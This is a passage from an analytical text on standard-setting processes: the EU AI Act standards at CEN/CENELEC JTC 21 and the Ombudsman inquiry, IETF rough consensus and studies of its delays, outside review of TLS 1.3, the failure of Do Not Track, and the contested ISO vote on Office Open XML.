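CEN and CENELEC evidently thought that fewer people should do the drafting. *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (October 2025) announced that a small group of experts who were already active would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then give final comments before the public enquiry. The drafts on risk management, cybersecurity and logging all reached enquiry in May 2026. This is consistent with small groups writing faster, but the announcement did not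 name the six drafts, and pressure from the Commission could have had the same effect.

Under the same decision, CEN and CENELEC can skip the formal vote and publish a draft once the national bodies approve it at the enquiry stage. The drafters then deal with any comments in the next version. If someone like the test engineer in the earlier example spotted a gap during the enquiry, the first edition could still contain it, and once the Commission listed that edition, companies could rely on it until the committee finished the next one. The civil society organisations never had a vote, so postponing the comments affects them more than skipping the formal vote.

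### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman about the standards process on 16 July 2025, separately from its complaint about the consultants on the EU code. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants disclose their clients, release minutes and working documents, and ensure a better balance of interests. The Commission already applies similar rules to the expert groups that advise it on policy.

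The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry in September. In her letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she questioned the Commission's earlier statement that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produced or how they produced it. She cited two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice, which held in 2016 that the Commission must subject this work to "detailed monitoring" and in 2024 that harmonised standards form part of EU law.

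In its reply, the Commission accepted that it had to monitor the process and check the finished standards, but said the technical content was up to the standards bodies. It said it held no documents showing who employed the experts, since the members' platform shows only which national body appointed each of them. This makes its assurances about balance less convincing, because officials who don't know whom the experts work for can't easily tell whether one company is represented in several delegations.

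The Commission also rejected applying the rules for expert groups to JTC 21, because members of those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest. That requirement would exclude every company that provides AI systems, along with its technical knowledge. This is a good objection to banning conflicts of interest but not to requiring their disclosure, since an engineer could state that she works for IBM and continue drafting.

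The disagreement over minutes was mainly legal. The Commission argued that a standard becomes part of EU law only once the Official Journal lists it, so the 2024 ruling gave the public no right to see drafts or minutes. It also argued that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards. In April 2026 the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* replied that the court had not decided whether the public interest might extend to drafting documents. The Commission may be right about the law, but its reading gives people a right to see a standard only when it is too late to influence it.

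Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) credits the Commission with concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, a meaningful review of the finished standards, and efforts to bring in civil society. But Anjinho encouraged the Commission to press those bodies for more openness and made a series of non-binding suggestions. Her finding concerns the Commission's conduct and doesn't settle whether companies dominate JTC 21.

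### Faster standards with more participants

Seven weeks before that decision, on 6 October 2026, the Commission proposed a new law on European standardisation. The law aims to cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). The Commission would set clearer deadlines and clarify when it can use "common specifications", technical rules it adopts itself when a standard isn't ready. It could also draw on specifications from other organisations, and companies could use interim results to support their claims of conformity.

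The same proposal would strengthen the duty of European and national standards bodies to include small firms, civil society, academics and public authorities. It would also add transparency requirements and guarantee free access to standards that support EU law. OpenForum Europe, which promotes open technology, welcomed the proposal's publication (Adach, 2026, *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*).

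These aims are compatible if most of the two years saved would otherwise have been spent waiting. The Commission's evaluation of the current law found that long procedures, and the cost of following them, were among the main difficulties for the organisations it funds. If two companies stop blocking each other a year earlier, a consumer group has a year less of meetings to attend. A credible threat of common specifications could produce that result by giving both companies more to lose from delay, regardless of how many others took part.

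The threat has not been very credible so far. In February 2026, with the AI standards well behind schedule, the Commission said it had no current plans for common specifications and might issue guidance instead. The EU then postponed the duties, so a company negotiating the next standard could reasonably expect another extension.

If the drafting itself has to go faster, small organisations will find it harder to keep up. Suppose following one standard properly takes 60 working days. Over six years, that is 10 days a year, so an expert with 60 days a year to spare can follow six standards at once. Over four years, it is 15 days a year, so the same expert can follow only four. A large company can assign another employee, but a trade union would need a bigger grant. Requiring standards bodies to include such groups won't help much unless someone also pays for the extra days.

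The alternative routes could also undercut the wider participation. If the Commission adopts a specification written by an industry consortium, the new duties on European and national standards bodies may not have applied to its authors. The risk depends largely on the conditions the law attaches to such specifications. Parliament and the member states still have to agree on the proposal, so JTC 21 will probably finish most of its high-risk standards under the old rules.

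## The Internet Engineering Task Force: open membership and slower standards

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the protocols that computers use to communicate, including those that carry web pages, route traffic and encrypt connections. Twenty-one people attended its first meeting in 1986, and by 2001 its meetings regularly drew more than 2,000, as Simcoe recounts in *Delay and de jure standardization* (2006).

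The IETF is more open than the EU code's plenary or JTC 21. Anyone can join a mailing list, where most of the work happens, and anyone can post a proposal. People take part as individuals, not as delegates of a company or country, though many do so as part of their jobs. The IETF also publishes its emails, drafts, minutes and participant lists, as Perkins (2024) notes in *An Empirical Analysis of the Internet Engineering Task Force with Computational Methods*. Researchers can therefore measure who took part and how long the work took, which outsiders have struggled to do for the European processes.

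### Deciding without votes

The IETF has no formal membership, so it couldn't determine who was entitled to vote, as Mark Nottingham, a veteran participant, points out. Instead of counting votes, the chairs of each working group judge whether it has reached rough consensus. At meetings they may ask people to hum for or against a proposal to gauge support without a count.

A group has rough consensus when it has addressed every objection, even if it hasn't accommodated them all. *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014) concludes that a group may therefore lack rough consensus with a hundred people in favour and five against, if the five have raised a technical problem that nobody has answered. It may also have rough consensus with only five in favour and a hundred against, if the hundred are repeating an objection that the group has already dealt with.

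Under this rule, the test engineer in the earlier example could delay the code until somebody answered the point about which version of the model to test. The 700 company employees who wanted to delete the requirement could not get their way through numbers alone.

The rule depends heavily on the chairs, who must decide whether an answer is good enough. Resnick wrote because he thought practice had drifted from the rule. The IETF was often letting the majority win, and many chairs had little experience leading large volunteer groups. He wrote that more and more people were leaving working groups convinced that consensus meant "horrible compromises to satisfy everyone's pet peeve".

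In *Review of: draft-resnick-on-consensus-05* (2013), a reader of an earlier version objected that Resnick was changing IETF practice rather than clarifying it. Under the older guidelines, the group's "dominant view" should prevail, though chairs were not to measure dominance by volume or persistence. A hum that many people join matters more under that wording than under Resnick's.

### From draft to standard

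A proposal starts as an Internet-Draft, which anyone can post. If a working group adopts it, the authors revise it in response to comments on the mailing list and at the IETF's three yearly meetings. A draft expires after six months unless its authors post a new version. When the chairs think the group has reached rough consensus, they issue a last call for comments within the group.

A steering group of about twenty people, most of them longtime participants, then reviews the draft and issues a second last call, this time to the whole IETF. The group can send the draft back if someone raises a serious problem. If the group approves it, the IETF publishes it as an RFC, the name for its published documents, and adoption is voluntary.

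Most proposals fail at the first step, adoption by a working group. According to Khare, Karan and colleagues in *The Web We Weave*, working groups adopt about 20% of drafts, and about 75% of those become RFCs, or roughly 15% of all drafts.

Some RFCs are standards, and others only describe an experiment or give information. Both kinds go through the same procedure, but the IETF formally endorses only the standards. That difference made it possible to study why the standards were getting slower.

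### Simcoe's study of delay

In the 1990s the internet changed from a research network into a business. Companies' share of IETF participants rose from about 50% in 1993 to more than 80% in 2001, and standards took longer. In a 2012 paper in the *American Economic Review*, Simcoe examined whether standards slowed down because companies were fighting over whose technology would be adopted. He used IETF records to test his bargaining model, which allows negotiators to offer each other concessions.

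He collected the 3,521 drafts that working groups considered between January 1993 and December 2003, and kept the 2,601 that went through at least one revision. Of these, 1,053 became standards, 553 became other RFCs and 933 expired. The remaining 62 were unfinished when he stopped following them in June 2008. He measured delay as the number of days between a draft's first version and its last. Standards took 774 days on average, or just over two years, and the other RFCs took 595.

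Simcoe measured commercial participation as the percentage of organisations with .com or .net addresses among those whose staff had posted to a working group's mailing list in the year before a draft appeared. He nicknamed this percentage the "suit-to-beard" ratio.

Companies may be drawn to harder technical problems, so comparing commercial groups with academic ones would have been misleading. Simcoe therefore used the other RFCs as a control. They came from the same kinds of working group, often the same group, and went through the same chairs and reviewers. But a company loses little when the IETF publishes a rival's idea without endorsing it, so nobody has much reason to obstruct publication. If commercial participation is associated with delay for standards but not for these documents, a slow chair or a difficult subject is less likely to be the explanation.

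That is what he found. For each percentage point of commercial participation, the gap between standards and other RFCs widened by 7.8 days. Commercial participation grew by about 30 points over the period, which implies 234 extra days, or nearly eight months. The estimate changed when he made the comparison in other ways:

| Comparison | Extra days per percentage point | Extra days for 30 points |
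|---|---|---|
| All standards and other RFCs in the main sample | 7.8 | 234 |
| Only documents with similar characteristics | 6.8 | 204 |
| Only documents from the same working group | 5.4 | 162 |
| Adjusted for drafts that switched from one type to the other | 12.3 | 369 |
| Standards alone, without a control | 4.2 | 126 |

The adjusted estimate of 12.3 is the least certain, with a margin of error running from about 1 day to 24.

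Simcoe didn't say what share of the slowdown these conflicts explain, but his figures allow a rough calculation. Standards took about 49 days longer each year, or 490 days over a decade. The main estimate of 234 days is a little under half of that, and the estimate in the last row of the table is about a quarter.

The two shares differ because the control documents became faster. In the main comparison, a 30-point rise in commercial participation went with standards taking about 135 days longer and other RFCs, the controls, taking about 99 days less. Counting the full 234 days assumes that standards would also have become faster if there had been nothing to fight over. A more cautious estimate counts only the 135 days by which standards slowed.

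### What the study can and cannot show

Some of the details fit Simcoe's explanation well. The effect was strongest for applications and the layer of protocols just beneath them, where companies were launching new products. For example, Microsoft and AOL both submitted instant messaging proposals to one working group while they were competing for users. The effect was weaker for the basic protocols that move data around the network, most of which engineers had settled before the companies arrived.

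The patent results give less support to the idea that companies were fighting over gains. If they were, groups whose participants held many relevant patents should have been slower too, but patents made no clear difference in the main comparison. Simcoe's patent measure was noisy, however, because he couldn't tell which few of a company's thousands of patents mattered to a particular standard.

The control group is also imperfect, because authors whose standard meets fierce opposition sometimes give up and publish it as an informational document. One proposal, for finding the names of computers on a local network, went through 48 revisions as a standard before it was published this way. Such cases put contested proposals in the control group and make the estimated effect too small. Simcoe tried to correct for this by counting words such as "must" and "shall" in the first version of each draft,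 because they indicate that its authors intended a standard. This correction produced the estimate of 12.3 days.

The main limitation for judging open participation is that the suit-to-beard ratio reflects both who is taking part and whether the subject is worth money. A mailing list full of company addresses indicates both, and Simcoe used the ratio mainly as a sign of the money at stake. His results therefore don't imply that a committee with the same money at stake would finish sooner if it replaced ten company engineers with ten professors.

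They also give a reason for caution about that remedy. Standards with an author from a university or non-profit had an extra delay of about five months, again compared with other RFCs. Simcoe attributes this to such authors having less to trade. Two companies that meet in several working groups can each give way in one, but a professor with a single proposal has nothing to offer in return. In the comparison within working groups, the extra delay fell to about three months and was no longer statistically significant.

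The study doesn't establish whether the extra months were wasted. Engineers may have spent some of them improving the technology. In an earlier analysis, Simcoe found that standards that took longer later received more citations, but he found no such pattern among other RFCs. Longer debate may produce better standards, or people may debate important standards for longer.

### Whether numbers mattered

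It is less clear whether the number of participants slowed the IETF. In a 2006 chapter, Simcoe took what he called a preliminary look at how the size, scope and composition of committees related to how long they took. He documented a slowdown that coincided with commercialisation, and ended with open questions about the politics of standards.

The 2012 study dealt with size only indirectly. Its main comparisons adjusted for how many drafts a working group was handling and how much email it had generated, so the effect of commercial participation does not just reflect how busy the groups were. But Simcoe did not report a separate estimate for the number of participants. In his theoretical model, more competing sponsors could lengthen or shorten the delay. The delay could shorten because each sponsor has only a small chance of winning when there are many proposals, and so has less incentive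 to hold out.

Later figures are evidence against the number of participants as the main cause of slower standards. According to Perkins, the number of people posting to IETF lists peaked in 2006 and then declined. Yet McQuistin, Karan and colleagues found in *Characterising the IETF Through the Lens of RFC Deployment* (2021) that the median time from first draft to publication rose from 469 days in 2001 to 1,170 in 2020. Their figures cover all RFCs and include the final editing, so they aren't directly comparable with Simcoe's.

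The remaining participants talked to each other more. In 2000, 5.5% of RFC authors exchanged emails with more than 25 people over the year, and by 2015 almost a quarter did. The lists carried 118,537 emails in 2020, nearly 400 for each of the 309 RFCs the IETF produced that year. A draft's progress may therefore depend more on how many participants its authors have to satisfy than on how many are on the list.

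McQuistin and colleagues looked for other explanations for the slowdown. RFCs had not become longer. They cited more earlier documents and, until about 2010, imposed more requirements per page, but neither trend was strongly related to how long they took. Documents with more revisions did take longer. Growing commercial participation can't explain much of the slowdown after 2001, because companies already made up more than 80% of participants. The conflicts may have intensified, since Simcoe's estimates of their effect grew over the period he studied. Nobody has repeated his comparison on recent drafts.

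Sodestream's *How Well Woven is the Web* (2026), a set of slides from a research project on internet standards, used data up to 2023 and concluded that the IETF community was still shrinking and producing fewer documents. In 2025 the mailing lists had 4,457 distinct posters, according to BTW Media's *mailing list consensus after the mailing list declines*, while the IETF sent its community survey to about 50,000 subscribed addresses, so fewer than one subscriber in ten was posting.

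### Who writes the standards

Open membership hasn't produced a representative set of authors. About 12% of RFC authors in 2020 worked for Cisco, which makes network equipment, and 7% for its Chinese rival Huawei. McQuistin and colleagues found that the ten most common employers accounted for 35.4% of authors, up from 25.6% in 2001. Academics made up 13.6% and consultants about 2%. Africa and South America each accounted for only about 0.5%, although North America's share had fallen from 75% to 44%.

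Olson's argument about concentrated stakes predicts this. Even so, no company comes close to a majority, and the leading ones change. Huawei's and Google's shares have grown, while Microsoft's fell from a peak of 3.3% to 0.7%. Drafts written jointly by people from different organisations have also become more common. Khare and colleagues counted 772 in 2000–2004 and 3,083 in 2015–2019.

Influence is more concentrated than authorship. Khare and colleagues mapped who replied to whom on the mailing lists and ranked people by how often they linked other people. The top 10% sent almost 44% of the emails, and in the 2010s they wrote between 32% and 42% of the drafts each year. Of the 915 most influential draft authors of 2015–2019, about 250 worked for Cisco, Huawei, Ericsson or Juniper.

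In the year before their first appointment, 87.5% of new working group chairs were already among the most influential 20% on the mailing lists. The chairs, who judge whether the group has answered an objection, are therefore mostly well connected to the people whose drafts are under discussion, but they are also the people most likely to understand the objection.

Drafts by influential authors are more likely to succeed. Khare and colleagues used information about a draft's authors to predict whether a working group would adopt it. Given one adopted and one unadopted draft, a model using only the proportion of authors who were highly influential picked the adopted one about 66% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Drafts with an author from Cisco, AT&T or Juniper were also more likely to be adopted, while those with an author from China Mobile were less likely. This could be favouritism,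 or experienced people may write better drafts and know which problems a group wants to solve, and the data can't separate the two explanations.

Newcomers can get RFCs published. In recent years, about 30% of each year's authors had no earlier RFC in the data, which begin in 2001. Becoming influential is harder, and people now spend more years at the IETF before they reach the top 10% by influence. Someone who joins to argue about a single standard may be judged by people who have known each other for a decade.

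None of this shows whether the standards are any good. McQuistin and colleagues examined 155 RFCs that experts had labelled as widely used or not. The mix of companies and continents among an RFC's authors made no significant difference to whether it was widely used. Protocols were more likely to be widely used if they were limited in scope, and probably if they set out more explicit requirements. But wide use is a weak test of soundness, as the history of internet encryption shows.

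### How outsiders tested TLS 1.3

Between 2011 and 2015, researchers published a series of attacks on older versions of TLS, the protocol that encrypts the connection between a browser and a website. The IETF had published those versions before cryptographers found many of their flaws, so engineers had to repair software that nearly everyone online was already using.

For version 1.3 of TLS, the working group encouraged academic cryptographers to attack the drafts before publication. The IETF opened a single design to examination rather than holding a contest between rival designs, which was how the US government had chosen its standard cipher. The first draft appeared in April 2014, and researchers presented their analyses at a workshop in San Diego in February 2016.

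One of the most useful results came from Cas Cremers and three colleagues. They modeled draft 10 in a program that searches systematically for ways to break a protocol. They also added a feature the working group was planning, which would let a server ask who the user was after the connection had started. Using the program, they found that an attacker could impersonate the user.

Suppose an employee who logs in to a bank with a digital certificate also visits a website that an attacker controls. The attacker opens a separate connection to the bank. In each connection, the two ends keep a shared secret so they can reconnect faster. When the employee reconnects to the website, the attacker reconnects to the bank and copies the same random numbers and labels into both conversations. The bank then asks for proof of identity, and the attacker forwards the request to the employee. The employee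 signs a record of the conversation with the website, and the attacker passes the signature to the bank. Because the records of the two conversations look identical, the bank accepts the attacker as the employee.

The drafters fixed the flaw by making the signed record include a value that depends on the connection's secret, so a signature from one connection fails in the other. Other researchers showed how an attacker might make two computers use an older, weaker version of TLS, and the drafters added a signal that lets the user's computer detect this.

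Both results fit the prediction that outside reviewers help most on points that someone can check. Expertise mattered more than numbers here, since four people with a specialised program found a flaw that would be very hard to see by reading the text. Openness still helped, because the drafters took the four seriously without requiring a nomination from a national body.

Earlier proofs had not covered machines that share a secret key and can both start and receive connections. In 2019, a few months after publication, Nir Drucker and Shay Gueron described an attack on this arrangement. By sending a machine's messages back to it, an attacker can make it connect to itself while identifying the other end as its partner.

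TLS 1.3 came out in August 2018, after 28 revisions and more than four years. That was about 400 days longer than the median RFC of 2020 took, but cryptographers were responsible for only part of the time. When browser makers tried the new version, some firewalls and other network devices broke the connections, so the working group spent much of 2017 finding ways to make TLS 1.3 look like its predecessor to these devices.

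### The data-centre request

The most heated dispute was over who should be able to read encrypted traffic. Older versions of TLS allowed a method that let an organisation record the traffic to its own servers and decrypt it later with a single long-term key. Banks and other data-centre operators did this to investigate fraud and faults. But a thief or a government that obtained the key could also read years of recorded conversations. In 2014 the working group decided to remove the method, and TLS 1.3 instead creates fresh keys for each connection.

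In September 2016, more than two years later, a representative of a US banking industry group asked the working group to keep the old method. Kenny Paterson, a cryptographer who had broken earlier versions of TLS, refused on the public list, saying the aim was to make the internet more secure. In 2017 the operators' supporters proposed a way to reuse keys inside a data centre, and in 2018 they proposed a version that required the user's computer to agree. They argued that monitoring protected customers and that the alternatives were expensive. Opponents answered that nobody could confine such a feature to data centres, and that governments might require websites to turn it on.

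The group was divided, so neither proposal won the rough consensus that IETF rules require for adoption. The operators might have done better in 2014, when the group still needed consensus to remove the old method. They may have missed that discussion because few of them followed the mailing list. Open membership did not help operators who learned what was at stake only after the group had decided.

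The banks asked for a weaker requirement that suited their business, as the technology companies did with parts of the EU code. But they had to ask in public, where cryptographers could answer them, and the drafters left the requirement as it was. The operators' side then turned to ETSI, a European telecommunications standards body. In late 2018 ETSI published eTLS, a variant of TLS 1.3 with reusable keys. It changed the name in 2019 after the IETF complained that people would confuse eTLS with TLS.

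## The failure of the Do Not Track standard

Advertising companies that disliked the Do Not Track standard could leave the group writing it and carry on as before. Unlike the data-centre operators, they didn't need a rival standards body.

Do Not Track was a browser setting that let people ask websites and advertisers not to track them across the web. Consumer groups proposed the idea in 2007, modelled on the US register of phone numbers that telemarketers may not call. In 2010 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, called on the industry to lead such a programme. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which publishes technical standards for web pages, set up a working group in 2011. The group closed in January 2019 without an adopted standard.

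### A simple signal with a costly meaning

The signal was easy to specify. When the setting is on, the browser adds the line "DNT: 1" to each request it sends. *Explanatory Memorandum for Working Group Decision on What Base Text to Use*, by two of the working group's chairs (Schunter and Swire, 2013), quotes a Yahoo representative as saying that Mozilla needed only 13 lines of code to add it to Firefox. Firefox and Internet Explorer both had the feature before the group first met in September 2011.

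Deciding what a company should do when it received the signal was much harder. When someone opens a newspaper's website, the page usually also loads material from advertising networks. A network can store a cookie, a small file containing a unique number, in the reader's browser. The same network supplies ads to many other sites, so it can recognise the number there and build a record of what the person reads. Advertisers pay for ads chosen using this record, so a network that stopped keeping it would lose money.

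The group divided the work into two documents. *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)* (Fielding and Singer, 2019) describes the signal and explicitly leaves open what a recipient must do about it. *Tracking Compliance and Scope* (Doty, West and colleagues, 2019) sets out the duties of a company that claims to comply.

### Who took part

Tene and Hughes (2014) report in *The Promise and Shortcomings of Privacy Multistakeholder Policymaking* that the group had 99 participants from 42 organisations, plus seven invited experts, in March 2014. They interviewed six people, including participants from both sides, but quoted far more from Jonathan Mayer, a Stanford graduate student who argued for strict privacy rules, than from the other five. Their account of people's motives therefore relies heavily on an advocate, though the group's public records confirm much of the chronology.

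Large companies paid more than $68,000 in fees to take part, and large non-profits paid $7,900. Invited experts paid no fees, but the privacy advocates among them volunteered their time, while company lawyers attended as part of their jobs. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, started W3C's Do-Not-Track Community Group so that consumer organisations could comment without joining the calls and meetings.

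More advertising representatives joined the group in the autumn of 2012. The Digital Advertising Alliance, a coalition of the main US advertising associations, attended, as did those associations and some of their member companies. Mayer thought the advertisers had packed the group to block any agreement they disliked, not to win votes. Some industry participants complained instead that the fees and travel left participation to large multinationals.

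### What they argued about

The most basic dispute was over what "tracking" meant. Consumer groups and the FTC wanted companies to stop collecting most browsing data about people who sent the signal. Advertisers were more willing to stop using the data to target ads, but by 2013 the alliance no longer offered to do so.

The alliance's proposal defined tracking as keeping a record of the web addresses someone had visited. A network could read the addresses, convert them into scores and delete the addresses. Shane Wiley of Yahoo gave the example of a cookie numbered 1234 with a score of 4 for off-road vehicles and 14 for buying flowers. The network could keep these scores and use them to choose ads, even for someone who had turned on Do Not Track.

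Another dispute concerned permitted uses, the purposes for which companies could keep data despite the signal. Advertisers wanted to keep detailed records for a year to prove that they had delivered ads, and for up to seven years for auditors. Security staff might need data for years too. Companies said they would keep these records in their marketing database and control who could see what. Consumer advocates replied that people would gain little privacy if companies still kept their full browsing history.

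The chairs brought in outsiders to check some of this. Accountants from Deloitte explained what auditors needed, and the head of the body that sets the one-year rule for advertising records said the body had waived it for companies that asked on privacy grounds. The group still didn't agree, and its own technical experts disagreed about whether scrambling a cookie's number made the data anonymous. Expert review had helped the IETF fix TLS, where almost everyone wanted the flaws gone, but the answers about Do Not Track would cost one side money.

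The third dispute was over whether a browser could send the signal without asking its user. In June 2012 the group agreed that it could not. Microsoft had announced days earlier that its next version of Internet Explorer would send the signal by default, and it confirmed the plan in August. All six of Tene and Hughes' interviewees described Microsoft's decision as a disaster for the talks.

The advertisers' figures help explain why. By April 2013, fewer than 2 million people in the United States, under 1% of the population, had used the alliance's own opt-out. Honouring a signal that few people sent would have cost advertisers little. But in July a lawyer for the Interactive Advertising Bureau, one of the alliance's members, reported that 20–25% of users were sending the signal and said he expected the share to reach 50% before long. He said the industry could no longer treat the signal as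 an opt-out.

### The chairs choose a text

At first the chairs acted mainly as facilitators. Matthias Schunter of IBM led the work on the signal, and Aleecia McDonald of Mozilla led the work on its meaning. Participants didn't know how much agreement they needed to make a decision. Sometimes they hummed to show support, as at the IETF, and sometimes they voted by typing "+1" or "-1". According to Mayer, the early chairs sought agreement among tracking companies, browser makers and user advocates, which in effect gave each camp a veto.

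Peter Swire, a law professor, replaced McDonald in November 2012 and was firmer. In June 2013 he circulated a draft with a single answer to each disputed question. The alliance submitted its rival proposal, and on 15 July the two chairs chose Swire's draft as the basis for further work, giving their reasons in about 40 pages. Wiley (2013) objected that this was not a "group decision", because the industry's proposal seemed to have drawn the fewest objections.

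Privacy advocates weren't satisfied either. Mayer resigned on 30 July, in a letter that Chester (2013), another advocate, quoted in his reply. Mayer had counted 10 meetings, 78 conference calls and 7,148 emails by June, and the group was 18 months behind its original schedule. He complained that the chairs could set aside any rule or deadline, which he called "the absence of process."

Swire left in August to join a presidential review of US intelligence, and the alliance withdrew on 17 September. Mastria (2013), the alliance's managing director, wrote that after two years the group had not even defined tracking. He accused Swire of rejecting the alliance's ideas "out of hand". That accusation is hard to accept, because the alliance's own lawyer had presented the framework the group discussed at its May meeting. Mayer also complained about procedure, and his complaints are harder to dismiss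 as an excuse for losing because he had opposed the alliance's proposal.

Swire (2013) replied within hours. He admitted he could have handled some of the procedure better, but he no longer saw any way to reach a standard that both sides would actively support.

### A finished text that few companies used

The remaining members then voted on whether to continue. An article posted by Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, reported that 22 of 43 respondents wanted to continue and 17 preferred to stop. It also reported that 26 rejected the leaders' plan for continuing. The group continued, with two new chairs alongside Schunter. Some of the alliance's member associations stayed, according to Next TV's *DAA Exits W3C Do Not Track Working Group*. The alliance kept up its opposition from outside and, as Associations Now (2014) reported, asked the W3C to drop the project.

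The group went on to finish both documents, and by April 2016 the compliance document was ready for companies to try. Its definition of tracking covers data "derived from" a person's activity on other sites, so a network can't escape it by converting addresses into scores. Doty and colleagues list four permitted uses: limiting how often someone sees an ad, billing and auditing, security, and fixing faults. Companies must publish how long they keep the data. The alliance had wanted to delete two limits on unique identifiers, such as the numbers in cookies, but the text keeps both.

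The alliance's departure therefore did not dilute the text on the points it had fought hardest. Some wording remained loose, such as letting companies keep data for as long as was "reasonably necessary", but the rules were much stricter than the alliance's proposal. However, they made little practical difference. By 2017 the group had one chair and a tenth of one W3C employee's time, according to W3C's *Tracking Protection Working Group Charter* (2016). When the W3C closed the group, Jia (2019) gave the reason that "adoption has not proceeded".

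### Why it failed

The number of participants explains little of the failure. The same people worked on both documents, and in 2012 they settled several questions about the signal, but a year later they still disagreed about what tracking was. The EU code had about ten times as many participants and was still published, ten weeks late. If Mayer was right that advertisers packed the group, adding members did give them a way to obstruct it, but that depended on who the new members were and on a rule that required opponents to agree.

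The first two years resembled a war of attrition, and a good explanation is that the participants had opposed interests and nobody could decide between them. But in July 2013 the chairs chose a text, and two months later the Digital Advertising Alliance walked out. The group eventually produced a document because the chairs had the authority to decide what it said, but that authority did not make anyone comply.

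The talks stalled and the standard was not adopted because there was no legal penalty. Tene and Hughes observed that companies lost nothing by delaying, since no existing regulation backed the talks. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who took part early on, said that the prospect of a federal law had brought advertisers into the negotiations. In comments quoted by Stanford CIS's *How the tragic death of Do Not Track ruined the web*, he added that once the law failed to appear, long negotiations helped the industry by making regulation seem unnecessary. Narayanan was on the privacy side, but the timing is consistent with his account. At a White House event in February 2012, the alliance said it expected to recognise browser signals within nine months.

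An earlier W3C project supports the same conclusion. In 2002 the consortium published P3P, a format that let websites describe their privacy policies to browsers. The drafters reached agreement that time, but only one major browser adopted it, and thousands of sites published false policies to get around that browser's cookie blocking.

Legal pressure also has to apply to the standard itself. In its last two years, the group examined whether Do Not Track could help companies meet EU rules on consent to tracking. Those rules carried heavy fines, but they did not require websites to obey the signal, and companies could ask for consent through pop-up notices instead.

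### A later signal with a law behind it

In 2020 a smaller group of privacy researchers, campaigners and sympathetic companies created Global Privacy Control. It is technically almost the same as Do Not Track, with the browser adding one short line to each web request, but California's privacy rules require the businesses they cover to treat that line as a valid request not to sell the user's data. In 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle a case in which the state's attorney general accused it of ignoring the signal, among other things.

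This success can't be credited to the smaller group alone, because its members had an easier job. California's legislature had already defined what counted as selling data, so they didn't have to negotiate the meaning of the signal with advertising companies. They also asked for less, because a company that receives the signal may still collect data for its own use. The conflict that had divided the W3C group had moved into state politics, where a majority could resolve it. One settlement shows that ignoring the signal can now be expensive, but not how many websites obey it.

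### When companies can take part and walk away

Suppose honouring the signal costs an advertising network $10 million a year, and openly ignoring it costs $1 million in lost goodwill. If nothing else is at stake, the network will comply only with a rule that costs it less than $1 million. A better-balanced group or a stronger chair could improve the rule's wording but would not change that limit. If a law adds an expected fine of $12 million for ignoring the signal, the network has reason to follow the $10 million rule even if it voted against it.

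A safety code's drafters would face the same limit if companies could leave without consequences. They could write rules the companies were willing to follow anyway, or stricter rules the companies would ignore. The EU's drafters had more room because a provider that refused to sign their code still had to obey the AI Act.

Voluntary compliance is a problem only when companies lose more than they gain by following a rule. IETF standards are voluntary too, but browser makers have a reason to adopt TLS 1.3 because their users want secure connections. Similarly, an AI company benefits from protecting its models from theft and may do so without a law, but it has much less to gain from reporting its own accidents.

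## The contested vote on Microsoft's document format at ISO

The advertising companies abandoned Do Not Track because they did not need a standard, but Microsoft wanted one for Office Open XML, its format for text documents, spreadsheets and presentations. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a network of national standards bodies, had already approved a rival format called OpenDocument. Competitors such as IBM were urging governments to require OpenDocument, so ISO's approval of Office Open XML had commercial value for Microsoft.

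### The fast track and its two tests

Microsoft wrote the specification and took it to Ecma International, an industry association, which published it as a standard after other companies worked on it. In December 2006 Ecma submitted it to JTC 1, the committee that ISO runs with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), under a fast-track procedure that lets an industry group present a finished text. National bodies then have one month to review the text and five months to vote, according to Cover Pages' *Ballot Close on ISO/IEC DIS 29500* (2007), a copy of ISO's announcement.

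Each country chooses how closely to follow a committee. Participating members, or P-members, must attend meetings and vote, while observers may comment. At this stage, all national bodies can vote regardless of status (Diaz, Dudouet and colleagues, 2009, *Gouverner la standardisation par les changements d'arène*). To pass, a draft needs approval from at least two-thirds of the P-members voting, and no more than a quarter of all national bodies voting may reject it. Abstentions are excluded from both calculations.

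Electronic Frontier Finland (2008), a digital rights group critical of the process, published the counts for both ballots:

| Test | Threshold | September 2007 | March 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-members in favour | At least 66.7% | 17 of 32 (53%) | 24 of 32 (75%) |
| All national bodies against | At most 25% | 18 of 69 (26%) | 10 of 71 (14%) |

In 2007, the format fell five votes short on the first test, which required approval from 22 of the 32 P-members. It failed the second by a single vote, since one fewer negative vote would have left 17 out of 68, exactly the quarter allowed.

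National bodies could change their votes after a meeting to settle their comments. Seven P-members switched from no to yes and three from abstention to yes, while three that had voted yes withdrew their support. Microsoft announced 86% approval and ISO (2008) announced 75%. Both figures were correct, though Linux Magazine's *Microsoft's OOXML is an ISO Standard* contrasted them. Microsoft's figure covered all 71 national bodies that voted, 61 of which approved. ISO's covered only P-members, whose votes alone counted towards the two-thirds majority needed for approval.

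### Eleven new participating members

Shortly before the first ballot closed, eleven countries upgraded to P-membership, including Ivory Coast, Cyprus, Jamaica, Lebanon and Malta. Nine of them voted yes, Ecuador voted no, and Trinidad and Tobago abstained. Among the older P-members, eight voted yes and 14 voted no. Electronic Frontier Finland (2007) calculated that a gap this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time if new and old members had been equally likely to approve.

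The gap doesn't show why they joined, and a country may legitimately upgrade because it cares about one standard. The upgrades also didn't decide either result. The format failed in 2007 despite them. Two of the eleven, Ecuador and Venezuela, voted no in 2008, so the group supplied at most nine of the 24 yes votes. Without the eleven, the format would still have had at least 15 of 21 votes, or 71%. Ecuador was the only newcomer that had voted no in 2007, so all seven countries that switched from no to yes were older P-members.

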